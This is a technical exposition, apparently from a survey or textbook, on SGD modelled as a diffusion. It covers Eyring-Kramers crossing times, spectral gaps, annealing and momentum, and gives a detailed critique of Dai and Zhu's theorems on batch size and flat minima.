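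Menz and Schlichting (2012), in *Poincaré and logarithmic Sobolev inequalities by decomposition of the energy landscape*, prove that the two time scales separate in general. They cut the parameter space into one region per minimum and show that the Gibbs distribution restricted to a single region has a Poincaré constant of at least order 1/T. The rate is T times this constant, so the time to settle within a region does not grow as the temperature falls. They then use an exact identity for the variance of any function f under the Gibbs distribution. With two regions that hold shares q₁ and q₂ of the probability, it reads

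variance of f = q₁ × (variance in region 1) + q₂ × (variance in region 2) + q₁q₂ × (difference of the two means)².

Settling within the regions controls the first two terms. The last term shrinks only when runs cross from one region to the other.

### The Eyring-Kramers formula

Let m be the minimum where a run starts and s the lowest pass to the other basin. With several parameters, s is a saddle point: the loss falls in one direction and rises in all others. For low temperatures, the mean time to cross is

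τ ≈ (2π/|λ₋|) · √( |det ∇²L(s)| / det ∇²L(m) ) · exp(H/T),

where H = L(s) − L(m) is the height of the barrier and λ₋ is the negative eigenvalue of the Hessian at s.

The barrier height matters most because it is in the exponent, while the curvatures affect only the prefactor. Runs stay longer in a flat minimum (small Hessian determinant at m) because they spend more time far from the pass. Crossing is also slower when the pass is flat in the direction of travel, because runs near the top drift back and forth before they fall to one side. Crossing is faster when the pass is wide in the other directions. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) compares this case to a broader mountain pass.

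In high dimensions, the curvatures can matter as much as the barrier height. Suppose a model has 100 further parameters, and the curvature in each is twice as large at the pass as at the minimum. With the same barrier height, the square root then contributes a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

For a single parameter, the formula follows from an exact expression that Berglund derives. In the double-well example, the mean time from −1 to 1 is

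τ = (1/T) ∫ dz ∫ dy exp( (L(z) − L(y))/T ),

with z running from −1 to 1 and y from −∞ to z. At low temperature, almost all of the integral comes from z near the top and y near the left minimum. Replacing the loss by a parabola at each of these points leaves two Gaussian integrals, √(2πT/|L″(0)|) and √(2πT/L″(−1)). Their product, divided by T and multiplied by exp(H/T), gives

τ ≈ 2π/√(2·1) · exp(0.25/T) = 4.44 · exp(0.25/T).

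The last column of the table comes from the exact integral.

| Batch size | T | Crossing time τ | Steps at η = 0.1 | Steps, exact integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.05 | 660 | 6,600 | 7,300 |
| 64 | 0.025 | 98,000 | 980,000 | 1,020,000 |
| 128 | 0.0125 | 2.2 billion | 22 billion | 22 billion |

Doubling the batch from 32 to 64 multiplies the crossing time by exp(5), or about 150, and doubling it again multiplies it by exp(10), or about 22,000. In the quadratic example, each doubling added only 347 steps. Halving the learning rate, instead of doubling the batch to 64, again takes twice as many steps, about 2 million.

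The exponential part of the formula goes back to Arrhenius's nineteenth-century work on chemical reactions, and Eyring and Kramers added the prefactor in the 1930s and 1940. Freidlin and Wentzell's theory of rare events established the exponent around 1970, but not the prefactor. *Metastability in reversible diffusion processes I* (Bovier, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2004) gave the first rigorous proof of the whole formula for more than one parameter. It reduced crossing times to electrical capacities, which can be bounded tightly from both sides. It also explains that some older texts have π in place of 2π because they give the time to reach the pass, and a run that has reached it still falls back half of the time.

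A single run's crossing time can be far from the mean, τ. At low temperature, crossing times are close to exponentially distributed, so the chance of still being in the first basin after time t is about exp(−t/τ). With batches of 32, about 5 per cent of runs cross within the first 340 steps, and 5 per cent still have not crossed after 20,000.

### From the crossing time to the spectral gap

Let q be the share of runs in the left basin of the double well. Runs leave each basin at rate 1/τ, so

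dq/dt = −q/τ + (1 − q)/τ,

and q − ½ decays like exp(−2t/τ). The spectral gap is therefore ρ ≈ 2/τ, about 0.003 at T = 0.05.

The Poincaré inequality gives the same answer. Its constant C_P is the smallest possible ratio of the mean of |∇f|² to the variance of f, reached when f is close to −1 in the left basin and close to 1 in the right one. The variance is then close to 1, but f has a slope only near the top of the barrier, where the Gibbs density is tiny. The best f has a slope proportional to 1/p∞, which makes the mean of |∇f|² equal to 4/∫(1/p∞)dw, integrated from −1 to 1. By symmetry, the exact crossing time is τ = (1/2T)∫(1/p∞)dw over the same interval, so T·C_P is again about 2/τ.

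If one minimum is lower than the other, runs leave the higher one much more often, and the gap is approximately the inverse of the mean time to leave the higher minimum. Bovier, Gayrard and Klein (2005) prove this for any finite number of minima in *Metastability in reversible diffusion processes II*. With n minima, one decay rate is zero and corresponds to the Gibbs distribution, n − 1 rates are exponentially small, and the next is of constant order. When the minima are suitably ordered, each small rate is the inverse of the mean time from one minimum to the set of deeper ones, so the slowest of these transitions determines the gap. Their theorem assumes that basins have different depths, which excludes the symmetric double well. Menz and Schlichting cover two equally low minima, and their formula gives 2/τ for the example.

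They also compare the Poincaré constant with the log-Sobolev constant, which controls relative entropy. In the symmetric double well, the two agree to leading order. If the minima have different losses, the log-Sobolev constant they obtain is smaller by a factor that grows like 1/T, which is small compared with the exponential factor.

With three or more basins, a mean crossing time can be misleading. Berglund describes a middle basin with an easy pass to the deepest minimum on one side and a harder pass to a trap on the other. Almost every run takes the easy pass, but the few that fall into the trap stay there so long that they dominate the mean time to reach the deepest minimum.

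### How the runs divide between basins

Once exchange between basins has run its course, the Gibbs distribution determines how many runs each basin holds. At low temperature, nearly all the probability in a basin is close to its minimum m, where

L(w) ≈ L(m) + ½ (w − m)ᵀ ∇²L(m) (w − m).

For d parameters, integrating exp(−L/T) with this approximation gives (2πT)^(d/2) · exp(−L(m)/T) / √det ∇²L(m). The first factor is the same for every basin, so

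share of a basin ∝ exp(−L(m)/T) / √det ∇²L(m).

Of two minima with equal loss, the flatter one holds more runs. With one parameter and curvatures of 0.05 and 5, the flat basin holds √100 = 10 times as many runs as the sharp one, or about 91 per cent of the total. The density is equally high at both minima, so the flat basin holds more runs only because it is wider. The Hessian determinant that sets this ratio also appears in the Eyring-Kramers formula, where it makes a flat basin slower to leave.

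This preference weakens when the flat minimum has the higher loss. If the difference is 0.05, the flat basin still holds 79 per cent of the runs at T = 0.05, but only 6 per cent at T = 0.01. The two basins hold equal shares at T = 0.05/log 10, or about 0.022. As T goes to zero, the runs concentrate at the lowest loss, and flatness affects the shares only between minima whose losses are exactly equal.

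With isotropic noise, the stationary distribution therefore gives extra weight to flat minima because they occupy more volume, but runs may take exponentially long to reach that distribution. This effect depends on the temperature and on how the model is parametrised, because stretching a parameter changes both the curvature and the noise.

The formula requires a minimum that is curved in every direction. If some direction has zero curvature, the determinant is zero and the volume of the basin depends on higher-order terms. A similar problem can occur at a pass. Berglund gives an example in which a pass has no curvature in one sideways direction. The exponent in the crossing time stays the same, but the prefactor shrinks like T^(1/4).

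### Bounds that hold for every loss of a given kind

The formulas so far require the positions of the minima and passes, which nobody knows for a neural network. Cruder bounds need less information. One is the Holley-Stroock perturbation theorem, the comparison principle that already served for a bowl with small ripples. It works for any comparison loss V with a known gap ρ_V. If Δ is again the difference between the highest and lowest values of L − V, then

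ρ ≥ ρ_V · exp(−Δ/T).

The proof only compares the Gibbs densities p of L and q of V. The variance of f under p is at most max(p/q) times its variance under q. The Poincaré inequality for V bounds the variance under q by a constant times the mean of |∇f|² under q. That mean is at most max(q/p) times the mean of |∇f|² under p. The product of the two maxima is exp(Δ/T).

For the double well, let V be the original loss with the bump in the middle replaced by a shallow parabola that joins it smoothly on both sides. At T = 0.05, the best curvature for the parabola is 0.092, which gives Δ = 0.298 and guarantees a rate of at least 0.00024. The true gap is about twelve times larger, which is close for such a simple argument.

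The bound weakens quickly as the number of parameters grows. If the loss is a sum of ten double wells, one for each parameter, the parameters evolve independently and the gap is still about 0.003. But the parameters' contributions to Δ add up, so even with the best choice of V, the theorem's lower bound on the gap is less than 10⁻²⁴.

Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, prove a bound that does not require a convex comparison loss. Their algorithm adds isotropic Gaussian noise to every SGD step on purpose, so T is a setting that the user chooses. They assume that the gradient changes at a bounded rate and that, far from the origin, it points outwards strongly enough to drive runs back: w·∇ℓ ≥ m|w|² − b for every example, with constants m > 0 and b. Weight decay can enforce this. Inside a ball of radius √(b/m), the loss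 may have any number of minima. For d parameters, their bound on the gap is roughly

ρ ≥ exp(−C(d + 1/T)),

where C depends on the constants in the assumptions. They call the estimate very conservative. The exponential dependence on 1/T is unavoidable, they note, if there are several minima, because the Eyring-Kramers asymptotics already contain it. The dependence on d is avoidable in some cases. They give the example of a smoothed loss, for which the bound becomes ρ ≥ γ·exp(−4γR²/T). Here γ sets the strength of the smoothing and R is the radius of the region it averages over, and the number of parameters does not appear.

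Their full theorem bounds the loss on new data, and with the general estimate the number of steps grows exponentially with d. The theorem is also a weak guide to ordinary SGD, because they treat gradient noise as an error term in the proof and suggest suppressing it with batches of at least 1/η examples, where η is the learning rate. The theorem requires η ≤ (ε/log(1/ε))⁴ for an accuracy parameter ε. Even at ε = 0.1, this means a learning rate below 0.000004 and batches of at least about 280,000 examples.

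### The learning rate and the Witten Laplacian

Shi and colleagues study how the gap depends on the learning rate. They use a change of variables that turns the Fokker-Planck equation into an equation from quantum mechanics. With ψ = p/√p∞,

∂ψ/∂t = TΔψ − Vψ, where V = |∇L|²/(4T) − ½ΔL.

This is the equation of a quantum particle in a potential V, except that time is imaginary. Each energy level of the particle is a decay rate of the distribution. The operator −TΔ + V, multiplied by 4T, is called the Witten Laplacian, and mathematicians have studied its lowest eigenvalues in detail.

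In the double-well example, V has three narrow dips, one at each minimum of L and one at the top between them, because the slope of L is zero at all three points. Near each dip V is approximately a parabola, which gives levels close to 0, 2, 4 and so on at each minimum, and 1, 2, 3 and so on at the top. Since there are two minima, the two lowest levels are both close to zero. One is exactly zero and corresponds to the Gibbs distribution. Tunnelling between the two minima raises the other slightly, and this small shift is the spectral gap. The next level, close to 1, corresponds to runs that start near the top and slide off.

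Shi and colleagues use known results on these levels to show that, for a loss with at least two minima and no degenerate critical points,

ρ ≈ α·exp(−H/T) at low temperature,

where α and H depend only on the loss. They also assume that the minima and passes are in general position, without ties. H is the largest barrier that blocks a minimum from a deeper one. With noise of unit variance, T is half the learning rate. For H = 0.05, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces the gap by a factor of about 10⁴³.

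Their point that ρ does not depend directly on the number of parameters holds for H but not always for α, because α contains the ratio of determinants from the Eyring-Kramers formula. This ratio can shrink exponentially with the number of parameters, as it does with the 100 narrow directions.

Their simulation uses a loss with two parameters and four minima. All 10,000 runs start near the highest minimum, and both parameters must cross a barrier of about 0.11 to reach the lowest. The Eyring-Kramers formula predicts a crossing time per parameter of roughly 26 at η = 0.1 and 230 at η = 0.05. The approximation is rough at η = 0.1 because the barrier is only about twice the temperature. In the simulation, the runs with the larger learning rate did converge much faster, even when measured in training time instead of steps, but they settled at a higher mean loss.

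### When the slow rate does not matter

The loss can converge quickly even when the spectral gap is small. In the symmetric double well, the mean loss reaches its final value within a few dozen steps, because both basins have the same loss. The slow exchange between basins only changes which of two equivalent minima a run occupies. If half of the runs start on each side, in mirror-image positions, each basin already holds its final share of runs, and the whole distribution converges at a rate close to 1.

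Neural networks have many equivalent minima. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, together with their connections, moves the parameters to another point but leaves the network's output unchanged. The usual random initialisation draws the weights of such units from the same distribution, so the starting distribution is balanced between the copies of each minimum. Barriers between these copies can therefore make the spectral gap tiny without affecting the loss.

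The general bounds are pessimistic because they have to cover every loss that satisfies their assumptions, including one whose best minimum is a tiny hole somewhere in a high-dimensional ball. No local information would lead a run to such a hole, and finding it by chance can take time exponential in the dimension d. A particular network may have much lower barriers, but the theorems can't be used to check this. The time to reach the Gibbs distribution depends on all the barriers, while the time to reach a low loss depends only on those between poor minima and better ones.

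### Lowering the temperature during training

A high temperature makes crossing fast but leaves the runs spread out, and a low temperature does the reverse. This suggests starting hot and cooling slowly, which is known as simulated annealing. Raginsky and colleagues trace the study of such schemes for discretised diffusions to work by Gelfand and Mitter in 1991.

The classical condition on the cooling schedule follows from the crossing rate. Suppose the temperature falls as T(t) = c/log t. The rate of escape over a barrier H is then proportional to

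exp(−H/T(t)) = exp(−(H/c) log t) = t^(−H/c).

The integral of this rate over all future time is finite if c is smaller than H, so some runs never escape, and infinite if c is larger, so every run eventually does. Simulated annealing theory confirms this for general losses. The distribution concentrates on the global minima if c is above the largest barrier separating a minimum from a deeper one, but some runs can remain trapped forever if c is below it.

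Logarithmic cooling is too slow to be practical. For a barrier of 0.25, even with c at its limiting value of 0.25, the temperature reaches T = 0.05 only after 148 time units, T = 0.025 after 22,000 and T = 0.0125 after 485 million. Each halving of the temperature squares the time. If we cool by lowering the learning rate, starting from η = 0.1 at T = 0.05, reaching T = 0.0125 takes about 18 billion steps, because each time unit takes more steps as η falls.

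Practical schedules lower the learning rate much faster. At some point during training the runs stop crossing between basins, and each one then only settles deeper into the basin it is in. The final distribution looks like a Gibbs distribution within each basin, but the share of runs in each basin stays close to what it was when the crossings stopped. In the earlier example, the flat minimum has a loss 0.05 higher than the sharp one. If runs cross freely between the two basins at T = 0.05 and the temperature then drops suddenly to T = 0.01, about 79 per cent of them will stay in the flat basin, whereas the Gibbs distribution for the final temperature would put 6 per cent there.

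## Does a larger batch slow convergence? The theorem of Dai and Zhu

With isotropic noise, batch size barely affects how long runs take to converge in a single bowl, but it has an exponential effect on how long they take to cross a barrier. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (first posted in December 2018, revised in 2021), Dai and Zhu gave one answer for both cases, that the rate of convergence is proportional to η/B, so larger batches converge more slowly. The proportionality fails for both kinds of loss, but a corrected form of their theorem holds when the learning rate η and batch size B are constant.

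*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues, 2016) reported that large-batch training tended to end in sharp minima, where the loss curves steeply, while small-batch training more often escaped them. Dai and Zhu wanted to explain this. They define sharpness as the determinant of the Hessian at the minimum and treat finite and infinite training time separately. In finite time, they use the Eyring-Kramers formula, by which the time to leave a minimum grows exponentially with the batch size B, so a large-batch run may still be in a sharp minimum when training ends. In infinite time, runs favour flat minima at every batch size, but large batches take longer to reach them.

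The finite-time half of this explanation is incomplete. If two minima with equal loss lie on either side of the same pass, runs leave the sharp one faster than the flat one, and the ratio of the two escape times is the same for every batch size. A large batch keeps runs in whichever minimum they settle in first, sharp or flat. The formula therefore explains the observation only if runs usually reach sharp minima first, and Dai and Zhu give no argument that they do.

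### The assumptions and the theorem

Dai and Zhu allow η and B to change during training, so the temperature T(t) = η(t)β/(2B(t)) changes too and approaches a limit T∞. The noise is isotropic and, for the theorem, equally strong everywhere. They make three assumptions about the loss:

- A.1: L tends to infinity far from the origin, and exp(−L) has a finite integral.
- A.2: Far from the origin, half the squared slope exceeds ΔL (the sum of the second derivatives) by an ever larger amount, and ΔL becomes negligible compared with the squared slope.
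- A.3: The product of exp(−L) and the difference between |∇L|² and ΔL is bounded.

Most of this is for a temperature of 1. The last part of A.2 extends the growth condition to all other temperatures, so the Gibbs distribution always has a positive Poincaré constant.

Dai and Zhu check the assumptions for linear regression and for logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, but not for any neural network. In a footnote to the 2018 preprint, they concede that the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, violates A.1 and A.2 when there is no penalty. They argue that the results still hold if the parameters lie in a bounded region, but nothing keeps the diffusion in such a region.

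Under A.1, the stationary density is the Gibbs density proportional to exp(−L/T∞). Theorem 1 states that there is a time t₀ such that, for all t > t₀,

χ²(t) ≤ ( C_P T∞ (t − t₀) + χ²(t₀) ) · exp( −C_P T∞ (t − t₀) ).

Since T∞ is proportional to the limiting value of η/B, the exponent seems to be proportional to it too. Dai and Zhu conclude that training "with increasing batch size converges exponentially slower". That claim is too strong even on their own reading, because if C_P is a fixed number, doubling the batch only doubles the time to converge.

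### The Poincaré constant depends on the batch size

The main text defines C_P as the Poincaré constant for exp(−L), the Gibbs density at T = 1, which would make it independent of B. But the proof applies the Poincaré inequality to the actual stationary density, so C_P depends on T∞ and therefore on B.

For a quadratic loss with curvature λ, exp(−L) is a Gaussian with variance 1/λ and C_P = λ. The stationary density has variance T∞/λ, so its constant is λ/T∞. The temperature cancels in the product C_P T∞, which equals λ, so batch size has no effect on the rate.

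For the double well (w² − 1)²/4, the constant for exp(−L) is about 0.8. The table compares the rate C_P T∞ obtained from the fixed constant with the true spectral gap ρ, again for η = 0.1 and β = 32.

| Batch size | T | Quadratic (λ = 1), fixed C_P | Quadratic, true ρ | Double well, fixed C_P | Double well, true ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0027 |
| 64 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
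| 128 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0000000009 |

In the quadratic case, the fixed constant C_P gives a rate that is too low and that falls as the batch size grows, although the true rate stays the same. In the double well, it gives a rate that is too high, by a factor of about ten million at B = 128. A larger batch does slow convergence exponentially in the double well, as Dai and Zhu wrote, but their formula with a fixed C_P does not show this exponential slowdown.

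The 2018 preprint warned that C_P can be exponentially small in the number of parameters, citing a bound by Raginsky and colleagues. That bound also contains exp(−C/T), which suggests that batch size affects C_P. The 2021 version omits the warning. By then, Shi and colleagues had published the correct dependence on the learning rate and noted that batch size enters through the same ratio η/B.

### Schedules that settle slowly

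The proof also has a problem when the temperature changes over time. Near the end, Dai and Zhu arrive at

dχ²/dt ≤ C_P T∞ (1 − χ²) for t > t₀.

The 1 in brackets comes from the difference between T(t) and T∞, which goes to zero, but Dai and Zhu replace this difference with a constant upper bound. They then use Gronwall's inequality, a standard tool for bounding solutions of differential equations, to conclude that χ² decays to zero. That doesn't follow, because a χ² that stays at 1 forever also satisfies their inequality for χ². Their inequality only implies that χ² eventually falls to about 1 or less. The form of Gronwall's inequality they use requires a positive coefficient, and theirs is negative.

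A quadratic loss shows that the conclusion itself is wrong. Let the curvature be λ and let the temperature approach its limit as T(t) = T∞ + a/t. The variance v of the runs obeys

dv/dt = −2λv + 2T(t),

and its excess over the final value T∞/λ is approximately a/(λt) at late times. For two Gaussians with the same mean, χ² is about half the square of the relative difference in variance, which here gives a²/(2T∞²t²). So χ² decays like 1/t², not exponentially.

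For example, if λ = 1, T∞ = a = 0.01, η = 0.1 and β = 6.4, the batch size grows from 16 at t = 1 towards 32. At t = 100, the variance is still 1 per cent too large and χ² is about 0.00005. Between t = 100 and t = 200, χ² falls by a factor of 4, while the exponential in the theorem falls by a factor of about 10⁴³.

The runs stay close to the Gibbs distribution for the current temperature, and that distribution approaches its limit only as fast as the schedule does. If η and B are constant, T(t) equals T∞ and the theorem is correct, provided that C_P refers to the stationary density. The earlier derivation then gives an exponent of 2ρ, which is better than the ρ in Theorem 1. If the schedule changes in steps, the theorem applies after the last change only if χ² is finite at that point. A large cut in the learning rate can make χ² infinite.

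### Flat minima: small balls and whole basins

Theorem 2 concerns the preference for flat minima after convergence. Dai and Zhu consider a ball of radius ε around each of two minima with equal loss and let ε go to zero. They find that the ratio of the probabilities of the two balls is

√( det ∇²L(w₂) / det ∇²L(w₁) ),

so the flatter minimum attracts more runs. The correct limit is 1. In a small enough ball the density is almost constant, so the probability is the density at the centre times the volume, and both factors are the same for the two minima. The mistake is in an exponent. The product of 1/√λⱼ over all curvatures λⱼ is the determinant to the power −½, but the proof uses the power −1. With the correct power, the determinants cancel.

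In the earlier example of two minima with curvatures 0.05 and 5, at T = 0.05, balls of radius 0.01 around the minima hold the same probability to within 0.2%, while the whole flat basin holds ten times as much as the sharp one. The square-root ratio is therefore right for whole basins at low temperature, which is enough to support Dai and Zhu's claim about equally deep minima. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* likewise finds that isotropic noise favours flat minima only polynomially.

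### Momentum

In practice, many training runs use momentum, which adds a fraction θ of the previous step to the current one:

zₖ₊₁ = θzₖ − ηgₖ(wₖ), wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + zₖ₊₁,

where θ is often 0.9. To obtain a continuous process, Dai and Zhu define a velocity v = z/√η and let each step take a time √η instead of η. Write s = k√η for this new time. The process is then

dW = V ds, dV = −∇L(W) ds − κV ds + noise, with κ = (1 − θ)/√η.

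This describes a particle that rolls down the loss with friction κ while random kicks change its velocity. The density ψ(w,v,s) of position and velocity together obeys the Vlasov-Fokker-Planck equation, also called the kinetic Fokker-Planck equation:

∂ψ/∂s = −v·∇_w ψ + ∇L·∇_v ψ + κ∇_v·( vψ + T_θ ∇_v ψ ), with T_θ = T/(1 − θ).

Its first two terms move probability along paths of constant energy L(w) + |v|²/2. The last term contains the friction and the noise, which balance when the velocities are Gaussian with variance T_θ. The stationary density is therefore proportional to exp(−(L(w) + |v|²/2)/T_θ), and the parameters alone follow a Gibbs distribution at temperature T_θ.

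Momentum of 0.9 thus makes the final distribution ten times hotter. *A Diffusion Approximation Theory of Momentum SGD in Nonconvex Optimization* (2018) finds the same factor 1/(1 − θ) for the variance around a global optimum, and Li and colleagues find that the final fluctuations grow in the same way. *On the Hyperparameters in Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum* (Shi, 2024) gives (1 + θ)/(2(1 − θ)) instead. This is 9.5 at θ = 0.9, but it is ½ at θ = 0, where there is no momentum and the factor should be 1. The formula is therefore reliable only for strong momentum.

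*The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (2023) proves that, as the learning rate goes to zero, SGD has the same limiting dynamics with and without momentum. This agrees with the factor above if the momentum run's learning rate is defined to include that factor. In this limit, momentum acts like a larger learning rate.

### How noise in the velocity reaches the parameters

The convergence proof for plain SGD does not carry over. With r = ψ/ψ∞, the chi-square distance obeys

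dχ²/ds = −2κT_θ ∫∫ |∇_v r|² ψ∞ dw dv.

Only the derivative with respect to velocity appears, because the noise acts only on velocity. The Poincaré inequality also requires the derivative with respect to position. If r depends on position alone, χ² does not fall at that moment, even if the runs are far from stationarity.

This doesn't last. Suppose the loss is quadratic with curvature λ, and the runs start with the correct spread in position and velocity and zero mean velocity, but their mean position is off by a. The slope of the loss accelerates them, and after a short time s their mean velocity is −λas. Friction then removes energy from the mean motion at the rate κ(λas)². The distance to stationarity therefore falls by an amount proportional to s³, which is very slow at first. Convergence of this kind, in which transport turns a difference in position into a difference in velocity that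 friction and noise can remove, is called hypocoercivity. Villani's *Hypocoercivity* studies it systematically.

The standard proof replaces χ² by a quantity that includes both derivatives and their product:

G = ∫∫ ( |∇_w r|² + A|∇_v r|² + 2C ∇_w r·∇_v r ) ψ∞ dw dv.

The constants A and C are chosen so that G is positive unless both derivatives vanish. The product term matters because its time derivative contains −2C|∇_w r|², which supplies the missing decay in position. Shi works through the argument for momentum SGD, which requires the extra condition that the Hessian grows at most in proportion to 1 + |∇L|.

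*Hypocoercivity and global hypoellipticity for the kinetic Fokker-Planck equation in Hᵏ spaces* (2020) recounts earlier convergence results. Desvillettes and Villani proved that the distance falls faster than any power of time, with explicit constants. Wu proved exponential convergence without explicit constants, and Talay proved it in the mean-square sense. Hérau and Villani later obtained exponential decay under bounds on the Hessian. *On the kinetic Fokker–Planck equation in curved geometry* (2026) notes that a general method in Villani's memoir gives only decay faster than any power of time, but also covers some cases where exponential decay is known to fail.

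### Theorem 3: momentum on a nearly quadratic loss

Dai and Zhu use this method for their theorem on momentum. They add an assumption, A.4, which compares the loss with the quadratic ½ω²|w|². It implies that every curvature of L, at every point, lies within some distance δ of ω². Their bound on χ² is a constant times exp(−2(μ − μ̂)s), where

μ = κ if κ < 2ω, and μ = κ − √(κ² − 4ω²) otherwise.

The correction μ̂ is (1 + √2)δ/(2p), where p is the smaller eigenvalue of the 2×2 matrix (1 C; C A).

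The exponent in the theorem does not depend on the batch size B, because κ, ω, δ and p do not, although Dai and Zhu write that the theorem clearly shows slower convergence for large batches. B appears only as 1/B in front of the exponential and in the starting value of G.

Dai and Zhu's μ is also too large by a factor of two. When κ < 2ω, the proof bounds the decay of G using a matrix equal to κ times (1 C; C A). This gives G ≤ exp(−κs) G(0), so μ should be κ/2. The other case needs the same correction.

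The bound is useful only if μ is greater than μ̂, which restricts the loss severely. With η = 0.1, θ = 0.9 and ω = 1, the corrected formula requires δ < 0.11, so every curvature at every point must lie between 0.89 and 1.11. The condition μ > μ̂ forces all curvatures to be positive for other settings too, even with the uncorrected μ. The loss then has only one minimum, so the theorem can't explain how runs escape from sharp minima. Dai and Zhu show that A.4 holds for linear and for penalised logistic regression, but they check only that δ is finite, not that it is small enough to give μ > μ̂.

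The quadratic loss with curvatures 1 and 0.01 fails this test, although we can solve it exactly. With η = 0.1 and momentum 0.9, the mean in the slow direction shrinks by a factor of e in 89 steps, compared with 1,000 without momentum. In the fast direction, the mean oscillates and takes about 20 steps instead of 10. These times are the same for every batch size.

Batch size matters again when there are several minima. Lee, Ramil and Seo (2025), in *Eyring-Kramers Law for the Underdamped Langevin Process*, proved the crossing-time formula for a double-well loss with momentum, which they describe as a long-standing open problem. The exponential factor is exp(H/T_θ), and the determinants are the same as before. Only the prefactor 2π/|λ₋| changes, to 2π divided by

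( −κ + √(κ² + 4|λ₋|) )/2.

In the double-well example with η = 0.1 and θ = 0.9, a batch of 320 gives T_θ = 0.05, and a crossing takes about 2,400 steps. With a batch of 640, it takes about 360,000. Without momentum, a batch of 320 would need about 10²³ steps. Momentum therefore makes much larger batches feasible, but the crossing time still grows exponentially with B.

Shi obtains the same kind of exponentially small rate for general losses with at least two minima. An experiment in the same paper compares SGD without momentum to SGD with momentum 0.9 on a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with η = 0.01 and B = 128. With momentum, the training error levelled off after far fewer epochs (passes through the data), but at a slightly higher value, as expected at a higher temperature.

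### The experiments

For the 2018 version, Dai and Zhu trained a four-layer network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They compared three values of η/B, with ten runs of 180 epochs each. Runs with a higher ratio moved to flatter regions sooner, but runs with a lower ratio had a lower test loss after about 100 epochs. Dai and Zhu linked this lower loss to an extra drift, −∇T(w), that appears when the noise strength varies with position. In their convergence theorem the noise strength is constant, so this drift is zero.

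The 2021 experiments were larger, with a four-layer network on MNIST and two convolutional networks, based on AlexNet and VGG, on CIFAR-10. Dai and Zhu tested four pairs of learning rate and batch size: η = 0.1 with B = 64 and 128, and η = 0.2 with B = 256 and 512. They trained each combination for 100 epochs, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. Because the determinant of the Hessian required too much computation, they tracked its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

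At equal learning rates, the larger batch ended at a higher norm. The two settings with the same ratio η/B followed similar curves, as the diffusion model predicts. On the VGG-type network with η = 0.2, the runs with B = 512 took 10,000 steps to reach a level that the runs with B = 256 reached in 4,000.

The pattern was similar with momentum and η = 0.1. On the AlexNet-type network, batches of 128 took 8,000 steps to reach a level that batches of 64 reached in 2,000. Raising θ from 0.9 to 0.99 led to flatter minima on two of the networks and sharper ones on the VGG-type network.

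These results support the claim that small batches reach regions with a low Hessian norm in fewer steps, but they provide little evidence about the rate in Theorem 1. The ratio of 10,000 to 4,000 steps is 2.5, close to the factor of 2 expected if C_P were fixed. In the Eyring-Kramers formula, a ratio of 2.5 would correspond to a barrier of about 0.9 times the temperature at B = 256, which is too low for the formula to apply. The runs may have been drifting down a slope with no barrier.

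The experiments also don't show that the runs had reached a stationary distribution. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 100 epochs with batches of 512 take 9,766 steps. The "10,000 steps" are therefore the entire run, and the norm might have kept falling if training had continued. Even a flat curve would not show that the distribution was stationary, because in the double well every average looks constant long before runs begin to cross between wells.

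The Frobenius norm can also rank minima differently from the determinant. A minimum with curvatures 10 and 0.001 has a norm of 10 and a determinant of 0.01, while one with curvatures 1 and 1 has a norm of 1.4 and a determinant of 1. The first is sharper by the norm but flatter by the determinant. The MNIST network also uses batch normalisation, which makes its output insensitive to the scale of the weights in the normalised layers. Doubling those weights leaves the loss unchanged but divides the corresponding second derivatives by four, so the norm can fall just because the weights grow. Without a penalty on the weights, such a loss also violates A.1, and no Gibbs distribution exists.

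Dai and Zhu also note that their theorems describe the diffusion, so the theorems apply to SGD in the long run only if SGD and the diffusion remain close for all time. They call it an open question whether this holds for non-convex losses.

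## From the continuous equation to finite learning rates

Whether SGD stays close to the diffusion matters for every convergence rate discussed so far, including Dai and Zhu's. Theorems guarantee that it does at small learning rates over a fixed training time. Over unlimited time, the guarantees need extra conditions, usually a convex loss. At large learning rates, the two processes can behave quite differently.

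### Agreement over a fixed training time

Li, Tai and E proved a weak approximation theorem, that is, one about averages over many runs. Take a smooth test function f and a fixed training time t. Then

|mean of f(wₖ) − mean of f(W(ηk))| ≤ Cη for every step k ≤ t/η,

where C depends on f, the loss and t, but not on η. In a single step, SGD and the diffusion have nearly the same mean and covariance, so the average of f differs by an amount of order η². There are t/η steps, and the differences add up to order η.

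In the coin-toss example, where L(w) = w² and every run starts at w = 1, the diffusion has mean exp(−2) = 0.1353 at t = 1. With η = 0.05, SGD has mean 0.9²⁰ = 0.1216, and with η = 0.025 it has mean 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.1285. Halving the learning rate halves the error, from 0.014 to 0.007.

The theorem is weaker evidence for the noise model than it seems. Perko (2025), in *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization*, points out that gradient flow, dw/dt = −∇L(w), achieves the same order of accuracy without noise. Li and Wang (2022), in *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent*, note that any smooth, positive definite noise covariance also achieves it. The noise changes averages over a fixed time only by order η, the same order as the error the theorem allows.

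To compare the models, we need the constant C or a higher order of accuracy. Perko computed the error to leading order for linear regression. The diffusion was usually more accurate than gradient flow because of the residual noise in the data, but the ranking depended on the batch size and how heavy-tailed the inputs were.

Li, Tai and E reached order η² by replacing the loss in the drift with

L(w) + (η/4)|∇L(w)|²

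and keeping the true covariance Σ(w)/B in the noise term. The added term corrects for the fact that SGD follows the slope at the start of each step, while the diffusion adjusts its direction continuously. In the coin-toss example, the refined mean at t = 1 is 0.1225 for η = 0.05, so the error falls from 0.014 to 0.0009. *Stochastic Modified Equations for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Infinite-Dimensional Hilbert Spaces* (2026) extends the second-order result to infinitely many parameters, but still over finite time intervals, and compares SGD with a discretised version of the equation.

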